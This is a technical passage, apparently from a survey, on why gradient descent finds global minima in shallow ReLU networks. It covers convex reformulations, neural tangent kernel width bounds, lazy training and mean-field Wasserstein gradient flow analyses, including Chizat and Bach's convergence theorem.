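Flat spurious minima remain, however. In the two-point example, suppose all neurons have positive output weights and are on only at −√3, with vectors of total length 0.475. Small changes cannot switch any of them on at √3 and so cannot reduce the objective below 0.549, which makes this a local minimum at every width. For m ≥ 2, we can leave it by merging the neurons at constant objective and then using one that has become idle to fit the other point. Kim and colleagues, citing an older theorem, write that every local minimum is global when m ≥ n + 1, but this example shows that the claim is too strong.

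In *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025) prove that nearly all regions of the weight space contain a global minimum and no spurious one if m is at least of order min(nᵈ, 2ⁿ), up to a logarithmic factor. For orthogonal inputs, a width of this order is also necessary, which means about a million neurons for 20 examples. Weight decay restricts the optimal networks from all those that fit the data to the ones among them with the smallest weights. A randomly chosen region is therefore sure to be good only if its neurons include all the patterns of an optimal network.

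### Why gradient descent may still miss the optimum

The convex program contains every pattern, but a network of width m has at most m at a time. Gradient descent can reach the others only by moving neurons. Wang and colleagues show that any stationary point of the network's objective is a global minimum of the convex program restricted to the patterns its neurons currently have. The trap with objective 0.549 is an example. If all neurons start with small weights, positive output weights and no activity at √3, gradient flow never activates any of them there. Kim and colleagues found that gradient descent sometimes got stuck on this dataset at width 3, and less often at width 5.

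Pilanci and Ergen trained networks of different widths on five points on a line. Stochastic gradient descent often got stuck with 8 neurons, but more of its ten runs reached the optimum with 15 and 50. The convex solver found the optimum in 1.2 seconds, compared with 421 seconds for gradient descent, but this dataset has only ten activation patterns. On 106 images with 100 input coordinates, they took the patterns of a trained network, added random ones and solved the convex program. This reduced the objective from 0.0042 to 0.0022, so training had missed useful patterns.

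The starting weights and the choice of algorithm also affect where training ends. Boursier and colleagues give an example in which training from small weights ends at a spurious minimum because it fits the data with as few neurons as possible rather than with the smallest weights. In Eshima and Yamada's experiments with strong weight decay, the global minimum was the zero network, which stochastic gradient descent reached but Adam did not.

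Kim and Pilanci prove a guarantee for gradient methods under a strong condition. If training converges and changes only a random minority of the starting patterns, the final objective is within a factor C√(log 2n) of the minimum. They checked the condition in experiments on random data and images of handwritten digits, but did not prove that it holds in their setting.

### Extensions

The same approach works for some other architectures. *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* (2021) extends it to networks made of parallel ReLU sub-networks, each with more than one nonlinear layer. *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) extends it to networks whose neurons communicate in pulses. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) assumes that most weights are zero, which greatly reduces the number of patterns. *Convex Optimization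 for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) uses convex two-layer networks to fine-tune models on human preferences. But a convex problem can still be hard to solve. For example, *Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting* (2026) rewrites the training of linear networks as a convex program of a type that is NP-hard in general.

The exact reformulation assumes ReLU neurons, a convex loss and positive weight decay. It makes no assumptions about the data. It gives the optimal value and describes all global minima for m ≥ m*, and it characterises the stationary points at every width. The result that the landscape has no spurious valleys requires m ≥ n + 1. Apart from Kim and Pilanci's conditional result, none of these theorems guarantees that gradient descent comes close to the optimum.

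## Why does gradient descent reach zero loss when the network is very wide?

In 2018 and 2019, several papers proved that gradient descent without weight decay reaches zero training loss if the network is wide enough. The proofs show that a very wide network has a global minimum close to almost every random starting point, and that gradient descent arrives there before the weights have moved far. They do not rule out bad minima. Over-parameterised here means wide relative to the number of training examples n.

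### A guarantee for any labels

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) study a ReLU network with output scale α = 1/√m in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*. Each input weight vector wᵢ is initialised from a standard Gaussian. Each output weight aᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability and stays fixed. Gradient flow trains the input weights on the loss ½ Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)².

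Suppose that the inputs have length 1, that no two of them are parallel, and that the labels are bounded. Then there is a number λ₀ > 0, which depends only on the inputs, such that a width m of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) is enough for the following guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the random start, at all times t,

Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)² ≤ e^(−λ₀t) · (its value at t = 0).

The theorem needs no teacher network and no assumption about the distribution of the inputs. The labels may even be random.

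### One equation for the predictions

The proof follows the n predictions uⱼ = f(xⱼ) instead of the weights. Under gradient flow, neuron i moves with velocity

dwᵢ/dt = (aᵢ/√m) Σₗ (yₗ − uₗ) xₗ,

where the sum runs over the examples that switch the neuron on. This movement changes the prediction uⱼ only if the neuron is also on for xⱼ. Adding up the contributions of all neurons, with aᵢ² = 1, gives

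du/dt = H(t)(y − u).

Here H(t) is an n × n matrix with the entries

Hⱼₗ(t) = (xⱼ·xₗ) · (the share of neurons that are on for both xⱼ and xₗ at time t).

This matrix is the neural tangent kernel for the input weights, since its entries are the inner products between the gradients of f(xⱼ) and f(xₗ).

If the kernel H were constant, the equation would be linear and we could solve it exactly. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, each eigenvector of H is a pattern of errors across the training examples, and the error along it would then decay like e^(−λt), where λ is its eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue would therefore set the worst-case training speed.

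The same eigenvalue, the smallest of H at the current weights, serves as μ in the PL inequality, because the squared gradient of the loss is (u − y)ᵀH(u − y). In the one-neuron example at the start, the neuron was off for its only training example, so H was zero and training could not begin. Du and colleagues show that with enough random neurons the smallest eigenvalue starts out positive and stays above λ₀/2.

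### Why the matrix hardly changes

At the start, each entry of H is an average over m independent neurons, so for large m it is close to its expected value. Take two inputs of length 1 at an angle θ. A random Gaussian weight vector is on for both with probability (π − θ)/(2π), so the expected matrix H∞ has the entries

H∞ⱼₗ = cos θ · (π − θ)/(2π).

The number λ₀ in the theorem is the smallest eigenvalue of H∞. It is positive if no two inputs are parallel, because the gradients of a neuron's output on the different inputs are then linearly independent as functions of the neuron's weights w. The gradient for xⱼ is xⱼ on one side of the hyperplane w·xⱼ = 0 and zero on the other. Each input has a different hyperplane, so the gradient for xⱼ jumps at points where the others don't, and a linear combination of the gradients can be zero for all w only if every coefficient is zero. If the width is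 of order (n²/λ₀²) log(n/δ), the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) is at least ¾λ₀ with high probability.

H changes during training only when neurons switch on or off for some example. Suppose that no neuron moves further than a distance R from its start. A neuron can then change sign on xⱼ only if |wᵢ(0)·xⱼ| < R. Since wᵢ(0)·xⱼ is a standard Gaussian number, this has probability at most 2R/√(2π), or about 0.8R. Each entry of H therefore changes by at most about 1.6R on average, and all n² entries together by 1.6n²R. By Markov's inequality, the total change is below 1.6n²R/δ with probability 1 − δ. This is at most λ₀/4 if

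R = cδλ₀/n², with c about 0.16.

As long as every neuron stays within this distance, the smallest eigenvalue of H is at least λ₀/2, and the sum of squared errors falls at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t).

The fast decay in turn limits how far the neurons can travel. A neuron's speed is at most √(n/m) · ‖y − u‖, and ‖y − u‖ shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t/2). Integrating over all time gives a total distance of at most

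2√n ‖y − u(0)‖ / (λ₀√m).

(The paper has 1 in place of 2, a slip that affects only the constant.)

The errors decay quickly only if the neurons stay close to their starting points, and the neurons stay close only if the errors decay quickly. Du and colleagues avoid this circularity with a proof by contradiction. Suppose that some neuron reaches the distance R, and consider the first time this happens. Until then, H is well behaved, so the neuron has travelled no further than the bound above. If that bound is smaller than R, the neuron cannot have reached R.

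The width must therefore be large enough to make the bound smaller than R. Since ‖y − u(0)‖ is of order √n, a neuron travels a distance of at most order n/(λ₀√m), while R is of order λ₀/n². So √m must exceed order n³/λ₀², which means m must exceed order n⁶/λ₀⁴. The factor 1/δ³ comes from using Markov's inequality to bound both the sign changes and the starting error.

With finite steps, some neurons may change sign within a single step. Du and colleagues bound the effect of these neurons and show that, with a step size η of order λ₀/n², each step multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − ηλ₀/2. Gradient descent therefore needs on the order of (n²/λ₀²) log(1/ε) steps to bring the error below ε. If gradient flow trains both layers, the error falls at the same rate as when it trains only the first, and the required width grows only by a logarithmic factor.

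### Two inputs, far apart and close together

For two inputs of length 1 separated by an angle θ, the diagonal entries of H∞ are ½ and the off-diagonal entries are h = cos θ · (π − θ)/(2π). Its eigenvalues are ½ + h and ½ − h. At 60°, h = ½ · ⅓ = 1/6, so the smaller eigenvalue, λ₀, is 1/3. At 10°, h is about 0.465 and λ₀ falls to about 0.035.

| Angle between the inputs | Off-diagonal entry h | λ₀ | Width bound relative to 60° |
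|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 60° | 0.167 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 10° | 0.465 | 0.035 | 8,300 |
| 1° | 0.497 | 0.0029 | 190 million |

The last column grows so quickly because the bound contains λ₀⁻⁴, and for small angles λ₀ is roughly proportional to the angle.

The eigenvalue ½ + h belongs to errors that are equal on both inputs, and ½ − h to errors that are opposite. When the inputs are 10° apart and H is fixed at H∞, the equal part of the error shrinks a thousandfold in about 7 units of time, and the opposite part in about 198. The opposite part shrinks slowly because almost every neuron that is on for one input is on for the other, so a weight change that raises one prediction raises the other by nearly as much. If both labels are the same and the network starts with output zero, the error has no opposite part and training is fast. λ₀ therefore measures how hard a given set of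 inputs is to fit with the worst possible labels.

λ₀ tends to be small for larger datasets, because some combination of inputs is nearly redundant. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, regard λ₀ > 0 as a strong assumption for this reason, citing a 2019 result by Su and Yang that λ₀ tends to zero as the training set grows. Because λ₀ shrinks as n grows, a bound that depends on both grows faster with n than its explicit dependence on n suggests.

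### How the required width has fallen

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the neural tangent kernel in 2018, slightly before the theorem of Du and colleagues. They showed that when every layer of a network with smooth activations becomes infinitely wide, the predictions follow the equation above with a fixed kernel over any finite training time, whatever the network's depth. H∞ is the corresponding kernel for a shallow ReLU network with fixed output weights. Du and colleagues proved their result for finite width, a non-smooth activation and unlimited training time. *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025) attributes fast convergence in both cases to a positive lower bound on the kernel's smallest eigenvalue. Also in 2018, Li and Liang observed that most neurons in a wide network keep their on/off patterns, but their theorem requires more width as the target error shrinks, so it does not show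 that any fixed network reaches zero loss.

The power n⁶ reflects the simplicity of the proof, and Du and colleagues expected better tools to reduce it. *Towards moderate overparameterization* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2019) lowered the requirement to md ≥ n², up to constants and data-dependent factors, where md is the number of weights. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best bound for plain gradient descent on shallow networks with the usual starting weights is now of order n^(5/3), due to Song and colleagues. The paper's main text states this as a bound on m and a footnote states it as a bound on md, but for a fixed input dimension both grow equally fast with n. For deep networks, the best width the paper lists is of order n².

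Eftekhari, Song and Cevher (2019), in *Nearly Minimal Over-Parametrization of Shallow Neural Networks*, had already proved that a number of weights linear in n is enough, but for smooth activations and a weighted variant of gradient descent. They also require a width of at least order n, so the number of weights is linear in n only when the input dimension is fixed.

Other results require a width that grows more slowly as λ_min, the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel, shrinks. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) gives the standard condition as a width of order λ_min⁻². Under this condition, moving the two inputs from 60° to 10° apart would raise the required width by a factor of about 90 instead of 8,300.

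Classification needs fewer neurons, because the network only has to give each example the right sign, not an exact value. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, prove that for shallow ReLU networks a width polylogarithmic in n, 1/ε and 1/δ is enough to bring the test error down to ε. They replace λ₀ by a margin γ, which measures how clearly the infinite-width kernel separates the two classes. Unlike λ₀, the margin depends on the labels. It is larger for meaningful labels than for random ones, for which it generally shrinks as n grows. According to a comparison by Li, Guo and colleagues, the required width also contains a factor 1/γ⁸, which is a hundred million at γ = 0.1. Their own theorem for deep ReLU networks has the same factor.

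The table below applies these bounds to n = 10,000 examples with d = 100 coordinates. It ignores constants, logarithms and all factors of λ₀ and δ, so the numbers reflect only the powers of n.

| Result | Training | Bound | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | gradient descent, squared loss | m ~ n⁶ | 10²⁴ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | gradient descent, squared loss | md ~ n² | 1,000,000 |
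| Song and colleagues | gradient descent, squared loss | md ~ n^(5/3) | 46,000 |
| Eftekhari and colleagues | weighted gradient descent, smooth activation | m ~ n | 10,000 |
| Counting weights | fitting arbitrary labels, by any method | m(d + 1) ≥ n | 100 |

The remaining gap is large for arbitrary data but can be much smaller for special data. For example, *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) shows that about log n neurons are enough when the inputs are nearly orthogonal.

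### What the constants add

The ignored constants are not small. In *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, Zhu (2026) wrote out the whole argument in Lean for networks with smooth bounded activations, both layers trained, and zero initial output. This required an explicit value for every constant and proofs of steps that informal versions leave unproved, such as the existence and uniqueness of the gradient flow.

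For the activation tanh, with inputs of length 1 and labels of size 1, his conditions on the width amount to

m ≥ 450,000 · n⁴/λ₀⁴ (approximately).

The required width grows as n⁴ instead of n⁶ because Zhu bounds the change in the kernel by n times the largest change in any entry, whereas Du and colleagues add up the changes in all n² entries. Zhu drew ten random sets of 16 inputs in 8 dimensions and estimates that their λ₀ values lie between 0.048 and 0.066. For a set of this size, the theorem requires about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ neurons at the median λ₀ and 5.4 × 10¹⁵ at the smallest.

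Nearly all of this width is needed to keep the kernel from drifting during training. Bringing the starting kernel close to its expected value takes only about 200 million neurons. Zhu shows that a sharper estimate of the randomness at the start would cut that number by a factor of 36 to 53, but would not reduce the width needed to control the drift. He concludes that the theorem confirms the classical theory but does not apply to networks of practical size.

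### A network that keeps its random features

The proof works because the neurons barely move, and this also limits what the network can learn. If the on/off patterns stay as they were at the start, the network computes approximately

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵢ aᵢ (wᵢ·x) · 1[wᵢ(0)·x ≥ 0],

where the last factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This function is linear in the trained weights wᵢ. Training only chooses how to combine features that were drawn at random before the network saw any data. This is the lazy regime.

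The weight vector moves a distance that does not grow with the width m, while the second derivative of a smooth network with scale 1/√m is of order 1/√m. The network therefore stays within about 1/√m of its linear approximation. Zhu points out that this argument requires measuring distance over all weights together. If we measure only the largest movement of any single neuron, the second derivative can be as large as √m and the bound fails.

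Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, show the limits of random features. They begin with a linear target w*·x, where w* has length 1, and r features wᵢ·x with random directions wᵢ. If r ≤ d/2, every linear combination of the features has a mean squared error of at least ¼ on Gaussian inputs, except with exponentially small probability. The features span at most half of the d input dimensions and are chosen independently of w*, so a large part of w* lies outside their span. Gradient descent on a single linear neuron would turn the neuron towards w*.

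For a ReLU target the cost becomes exponential. For any fixed distribution of features of reasonable size, there is a neuron σ(w*·x + b*), with ‖w*‖ = d³ and |b*| at most 6d⁴ + 1, that the features cannot match cheaply. With high probability, any combination of r of them with output weights vᵢ and a mean squared error below 1/50 satisfies

r · maxᵢ |vᵢ| ≥ e^(cd)/(200d⁴)

for a constant c > 0. Either the number of features or their weights must be exponential in d. The features of a lazy ReLU network are of this kind, and so are those of any other fixed kernel.

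The proof uses a wave-shaped function of w·x, built from 6d² + 1 ReLU terms in the same direction. Waves in random directions are almost uncorrelated with any function chosen in advance, so a modest combination of fixed features cannot approximate most of them. Because each wave is a sum of ReLU terms, features that approximated every ReLU neuron well would also approximate the waves, so the features must fail on at least one neuron.

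The theorem concerns high accuracy, because w* has length d³ and an error of 1/50 is therefore very small compared with the scale on which the neuron's input varies. If the weight vector is rescaled to length 1, the theorem excludes a mean squared error of 1/(50d⁶), but a fixed kernel may still give a rough fit. Gradient descent can learn a single neuron to high accuracy, although the existing proofs usually leave out the bias. Yehudai and Shamir also prove that wide networks in the lazy regime learn low-degree polynomials, with a width exponential in the degree.

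The theorem of Du and colleagues concerns the training loss, so none of this contradicts it. A very wide lazy network can fit every training example of a single-neuron target and still predict badly on new inputs.

### Do real networks train this way?

Chizat and colleagues argue that laziness comes from the scale of the model and not from its width as such. For a model f with squared loss, they compare how quickly the loss falls with how quickly the gradients change. Training is lazy if

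‖f − y‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖²

is much smaller than 1 at the start, where Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives with respect to the weights. Multiplying a model by a large constant makes this ratio small, provided that its starting output is zero. Almost any smooth model can therefore train lazily, whatever its width. For a shallow ReLU network, larger starting weights have the same effect.

They tested this by training student networks to match a teacher network of three ReLU neurons. In two dimensions, with 15 training examples and 20 student neurons, the training loss came close to zero from both small and large starting weights. From small weights the neurons turned towards the teacher's directions, while from large weights they barely moved. In 100 dimensions, with 1,000 examples and 50 student neurons, the test loss rose with the size of the starting weights until it matched that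 of the linear approximation. With an output scale of 1/√m, the test loss also rose as the network's width m grew, whereas with 1/m it stayed near zero.

Chizat and colleagues also trained two deep image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. They widened the networks seven- or eightfold and multiplied the output by 10⁷ to force lazy training.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
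|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The lazy networks did worse than older methods with fixed features, which reach 82% to 84% on the test set. They also failed to fit the training set, although they had far more weights than examples. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that some eigenvalues of the kernel are tiny compared with others. This is consistent with the theory, in which the convergence rate depends on the smallest eigenvalue, but it means that a guarantee of eventual zero loss can be of little use within a realistic training time. These results do not represent all lazy networks, since a specially designed one by Arora and colleagues reached 77.4%.

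Shallow networks become lazier with width in the theorem's setting, even when they are far narrower than the theorem requires. Du and colleagues trained ReLU networks of several widths on 1,000 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions with random labels. Wider networks converged faster, fewer of their neurons changed sign, and the largest distance any neuron moved was smaller. The theorem's lower bound on width exceeds 10¹⁹ neurons for 1,000 examples, even with its constant set to 1.

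In 2026, Tsipory and colleagues trained a shallow network from the usual starting weights and tracked how the kernel's features changed by measuring the angle between the gradients of the network's outputs and those at the start. Without noise, the run behaved as the lazy theory predicts. When they added random noise to the weights during training, the gradients turned substantially away from their starting direction, but the smallest eigenvalue of a closely related matrix stayed clear of zero. A positive kernel therefore does not require the weights to stay near their start, and Tsipory and colleagues use this to prove that noisy training converges.

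The evidence supports the lazy description for very wide, noise-free networks at scale 1/√m, but not for the networks that perform best in practice. Chizat and colleagues note that standard weight initialisation also leads to lazy training as all layers become infinitely wide, but that successful networks are far from this limit.

The theorems for the squared loss assume random starting weights, a suitable output scale, a kernel with a positive smallest eigenvalue, and a width polynomial in the number of training examples n. They allow arbitrary bounded labels and show that the loss falls exponentially. For classification, a much smaller width can be enough if there is a positive margin. Except for the results on weighted and noisy training, the guarantees apply only to runs that stay close to their random starting weights, and do not describe the landscape further away.

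## What changes when the number of neurons goes to infinity?

The lazy regime occurs when the output is scaled by 1/√m. With a scale of 1/m, the neurons keep moving however wide the network is, so no fixed kernel describes the training. The training still simplifies as m grows, because it comes to depend only on how the neurons are distributed over weight space.

### The loss is convex in the distribution

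At scale α = 1/m the network's output is the average of its neurons' outputs. Let u = (a, w) stand for all the weights of one neuron, and φᵤ(x) = a σ(w·x) for the function it computes. If μ is the distribution that gives each of the m neurons a share 1/m, the network computes

f_μ(x) = ∫ φᵤ(x) dμ(u).

The formula also makes sense for a continuous distribution over weight space, which describes an infinitely wide network. The distribution does not depend on the order of the neurons, so all reorderings of a solution give the same distribution.

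Let F(μ) = (1/2n) Σⱼ (f_μ(xⱼ) − yⱼ)² be the loss. If we mix two distributions in the proportions 1 − s and s, the functions they represent mix in the same proportions. The squared error is convex in the outputs, so F is convex in μ.

The loss is still not convex in the weights. Suppose there is one training example with target 1, and the network's output on it is the average of wᵢ². The network fits the example exactly if all its weights are +1 or all are −1. Averaging these two sets of weights makes every weight 0, so the output is 0 and the squared error is 1. Mixing the two distributions equally instead gives a network with half its neurons at +1 and half at −1, which also fits the example exactly. Mixing leaves each neuron as it is and changes only the proportion of each kind.

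*A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, 2018) shows that, under mild conditions, the lowest loss at width m exceeds the lowest loss at infinite width, taken over all distributions of neurons, by at most K/m for a constant K. This is because the average output of m neurons drawn at random from an optimal distribution has the optimal infinite-width network's output as its mean, and a variance of order 1/m.

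### How the distribution moves

Suppose we add a tiny amount s of a new neuron u to the network. To first order the loss changes by s·G_μ(u), where

G_μ(u) = (1/n) Σⱼ eⱼ φᵤ(xⱼ), with eⱼ = f_μ(xⱼ) − yⱼ.

The function G_μ is the first variation of the loss. Adding a small mass of neurons lowers the loss where G_μ is negative and raises it where G_μ is positive.

Differentiating the loss of a finite network with respect to the weights uᵢ of one neuron gives (1/m)∇G_μ(uᵢ). The factor 1/m only sets the speed, and measuring time in units of m removes it. Gradient flow then becomes

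duᵢ/dt = −∇G_μ(uᵢ).

Every neuron therefore descends the same landscape G_μ. The neurons affect one another only through the errors eⱼ, which change the landscape during training.

We can now drop the labels of the neurons and follow the distribution. The neurons at u all have the velocity −∇G_μ(u), and none appear or vanish, so the amount in any region changes only by what crosses its boundary. This is the continuity equation

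∂μₜ/∂t = div(μₜ ∇G_{μₜ}).

Along the flow, the loss falls at the rate ∫ ‖∇G_{μₜ}(u)‖² dμₜ(u), the average squared speed of the neurons. A network with finitely many neurons satisfies the flow equation exactly, since its distribution is a set of m moving spikes. The infinite-width limit therefore changes only the starting distribution, from m spikes to a continuous spread. *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) proves that if the initial spikes approach a distribution μ₀ as m grows, then over any fixed training time the finite flows approach the flow that starts from μ₀.

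The continuity equation is also a steepest descent for F, once we fix a suitable notion of distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance W measures how far mass has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*, compare the underlying problem to reshaping a pile of earth at the lowest cost. For two networks of width m, we match their neurons one to one so that the average squared distance between partners is as small as possible, and take the square root. Over a short time τ, the flow moves from μₜ approximately to the distribution ν that minimises

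F(ν) + W(ν, μₜ)²/(2τ).

This makes it a Wasserstein gradient flow.

Four papers reached this limit independently in 2018, and Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, credit all four with identifying the dynamics as a Wasserstein gradient flow. Mei and colleagues proved that stochastic gradient descent, using each example once, follows the equation when the width is large compared with the number of weights per neuron and the steps are small. Their error bound grows exponentially with training time, a problem discussed in the next section. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, treated the neurons as interacting particles and studied how the approximation error scales with their number. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, proved that the distribution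 of neurons under stochastic gradient descent converges to the solution of such an equation. These three papers mainly concern how closely training follows the limit. Chizat and Bach studied where the limiting dynamics converge, and proved the general result on global minima without added noise.

### Neurons have to travel

The convexity of F alone does not guarantee that the flow reaches a global minimum. F is convex along straight lines between distributions, and the flow cannot follow these lines. To go from μ towards ν along a straight line, a small share of the neurons must disappear from where μ has them and reappear where ν has them, but gradient descent moves each neuron continuously.

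In the example with target 1, suppose that all neurons start at w = 0. The output is 0 and G_μ(w) = −w², which has zero slope at w = 0, so no neuron moves. Moving a share s of the neurons to w = 1 would reduce the loss from ½ to ½(1 − s)², a decrease of slightly less than s. But the squared Wasserstein distance of this jump is s, so the steepest-descent rule adds a penalty of s/(2τ), which exceeds the decrease whenever τ is below ½. The flow takes infinitely short steps, so it never makes the jump.

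A few neurons elsewhere are enough to change this. Away from zero, dw/dt = 2(1 − f)w, so the output f obeys

df/dt = 4f(1 − f).

Suppose one neuron in a hundred starts at w = 0.1 and the rest start at 0. The output starts at 0.0001, passes ½ at about t = 2.3 and reaches 0.99 at about t = 3.5. The neurons that started at 0.1 grow to w = 10 and produce the entire output.

A distribution is stationary if G_μ has zero slope at every neuron it contains. It is a global minimum only if every neuron also sits at a lowest point of G_μ over the whole of weight space. Mei and colleagues show that a cluster of neurons can be stable while meeting only the first condition. Suppose that all neurons sit at one point u*, and that G_μ has zero slope and a positive definite second-derivative matrix there. Then neurons that all start close enough to u* converge to it exponentially fast, whether or not u* is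 optimal.

If the output weights are fixed, this second-derivative matrix is the inner Hessian from the theory of neuron splitting, and the result parallels that theory's test for any number of copies with positive shares. If the output weights are trained, the matrix cannot be positive definite, because G_μ is linear in a and so its second derivative with respect to a is zero. Such neurons therefore cannot form this kind of strictly attracting cluster, although flat traps remain possible.

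Mei and colleagues could also follow the flow to the optimum in a special case. The inputs with label +1 come from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 + Δ in every direction, and those with label −1 come from a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation 1 − Δ, so only an input's length helps predict its label. If the starting distribution of neurons is the same in all directions, it stays so, and only the distribution of their lengths changes, which reduces the equation to one dimension. No finite set of neurons has this symmetry, so the reduction works only in the limit. The predicted length distributions matched the histograms from a run with m = 800 and d = 40.

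For this problem they proved that stochastic gradient descent comes within any fixed margin of the lowest possible loss if d is large enough and m is at least a constant times d. It needs a number of examples proportional to d, regardless of m. The theorem requires starting weights that are smoothly spread and, for large d, give a lower loss than always predicting 0.

The guarantee also depends on the activation. Mei and colleagues replaced the increasing activation with one that dips before it rises, and trained 800 neurons on inputs with 320 coordinates. They tried starting weight vectors of length about 0.1 and about 0.4, and training ended at a low loss from one and a high loss from the other. The limiting equation predicted both outcomes. Both starts were Gaussian, so they spread the neurons over all directions. However, the network had no output weights that could grow to increase the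 contribution of a well-placed neuron.

### Chizat and Bach's theorem

The theorem applies to models in which a neuron can do this. Its conditions are as follows, where Φ(u) is the function that a neuron with weights u computes.

- Multiplying all of a neuron's weights by s > 0 multiplies its output by s². Chizat and Bach call such a Φ positively 2-homogeneous. Φ must also be differentiable, with a derivative that changes at a bounded rate on bounded sets.
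- The loss is a smooth convex function of the network's output. It may include a penalty on the weights if the penalty is also 2-homogeneous and not too irregular.
- The starting distribution lies within a bounded region, and its support (the set of points with neurons arbitrarily close by) separates a small sphere around the origin from a larger one. Every continuous path between the two spheres then meets the support. A uniform distribution on a sphere between them is an example.
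- A technical condition excludes pathological loss landscapes, in which the values of G_μ on the unit sphere that occur at points of zero slope fill a whole interval.
- The Wasserstein gradient flow converges, in the Wasserstein distance, to some distribution μ∞.

The conclusion is that μ∞ minimises F over all distributions. For finite networks whose starting distributions approach μ₀, the loss tends to F(μ∞) as m and t go to infinity, in either order.

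The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the flow converges to some μ∞ that is not a global minimum, and let G be the first variation at μ∞. We omit the penalty for simplicity.

1. **G is zero on the neurons of μ∞.** The loss cannot fall for ever, so the neurons' speed vanishes in the limit and ∇G = 0 on the support of μ∞. Homogeneity gives u·∇G(u) = 2G(u), so G is also zero there.
2. **G is negative somewhere else.** By convexity, every distribution ν satisfies F(ν) ≥ F(μ∞) + ∫G dν. If G were nowhere negative, no ν could have a lower loss, and μ∞ would be a global minimum. So G(u) < 0 for some u and, by homogeneity, along the whole ray through u.
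3. **Neurons near that ray cannot turn away.** Choose η > 0 and consider the cone of all u with G(u) ≤ −η‖u‖². The technical condition allows us to choose η so that G slopes strictly downwards into the cone at its boundary. As long as μₜ stays close to μ∞, the landscape G_{μₜ} has nearly the same shape, and neurons sliding down it cannot leave the cone.
4. **They grow without bound.** Inside the cone G_{μₜ}(u) is at most −(η/2)‖u‖². Hence d‖u‖²/dt = −2u·∇G_{μₜ}(u) = −4G_{μₜ}(u) ≥ 2η‖u‖², and the neuron's length grows at least as fast as e^(ηt).
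5. **This contradicts convergence.** If a positive share of the neurons is in the cone when μₜ comes close to μ∞, their average squared length tends to infinity. A flow that converges in the Wasserstein distance has a bounded average squared length.

Step 5 still needs a proof that a positive share of the neurons lies in the cone. At the start there are neurons in every direction, but those in the cone might have moved elsewhere by the time the flow approaches μ∞. Chizat and Bach rule this out with a topological argument. The flow deforms weight space continuously, and no neuron reaches the origin in finite time, so a closed surface around the origin can stretch or fold but cannot tear. At every finite time the support therefore still surrounds the origin, and every ray from the origin crosses it, including those in the cone.

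The argument requires only that the share of neurons in the cone is positive. The theorem gives no convergence rate because this share may be extremely small, and the neurons in the cone would then take a long time to have a noticeable effect.

A second theorem covers neurons of the form aφ(w) with a bounded φ, such as sigmoid neurons, whose output is homogeneous only in the output weight a. The support of the initial distribution must separate large negative from large positive output weights. This holds, for example, if all output weights start at zero and the input weights cover the whole space. Neurons in a useful place then grow at least linearly instead of exponentially.

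### What the start has to cover

No finite network satisfies the condition on the initialisation, because a path can always pass between finitely many points. In high dimension, the neurons of any realistic network are very sparse. A random direction in 100 dimensions lies within 45° of a given one with probability below 10⁻¹⁵, so having a neuron within 45° of every direction takes more than 10¹⁵ neurons.

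Chizat and Bach's experiments succeeded with relatively few neurons. For a teacher with four ReLU neurons and two-dimensional weight vectors, training failed with 5 student neurons but succeeded with 10 and with 100. With 100-dimensional inputs and a teacher of 20 neurons, a student only slightly wider than the teacher was enough, for both ReLU and sigmoid neurons. When they fixed the input weights and optimised only the output weights, which is a convex problem, students of comparable width stayed far from the optimum. They note that fixing the input weights requires a number of neurons exponential in the dimension.

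For a given number of neurons, their initial distribution also matters. In another experiment, Chizat and Bach recovered a signal of five spikes from a blurred, noisy observation. This problem has the same form, with each particle's position and weight in place of a neuron's input and output weights. When all weights started at zero, slightly more than 7 particles were enough. When they all started at +1, 15 particles failed and 30 succeeded, because particles that needed a negative weight first had to pass through zero close to the right position. With half the weights at +1 and half at −1, 10 particles were enough.

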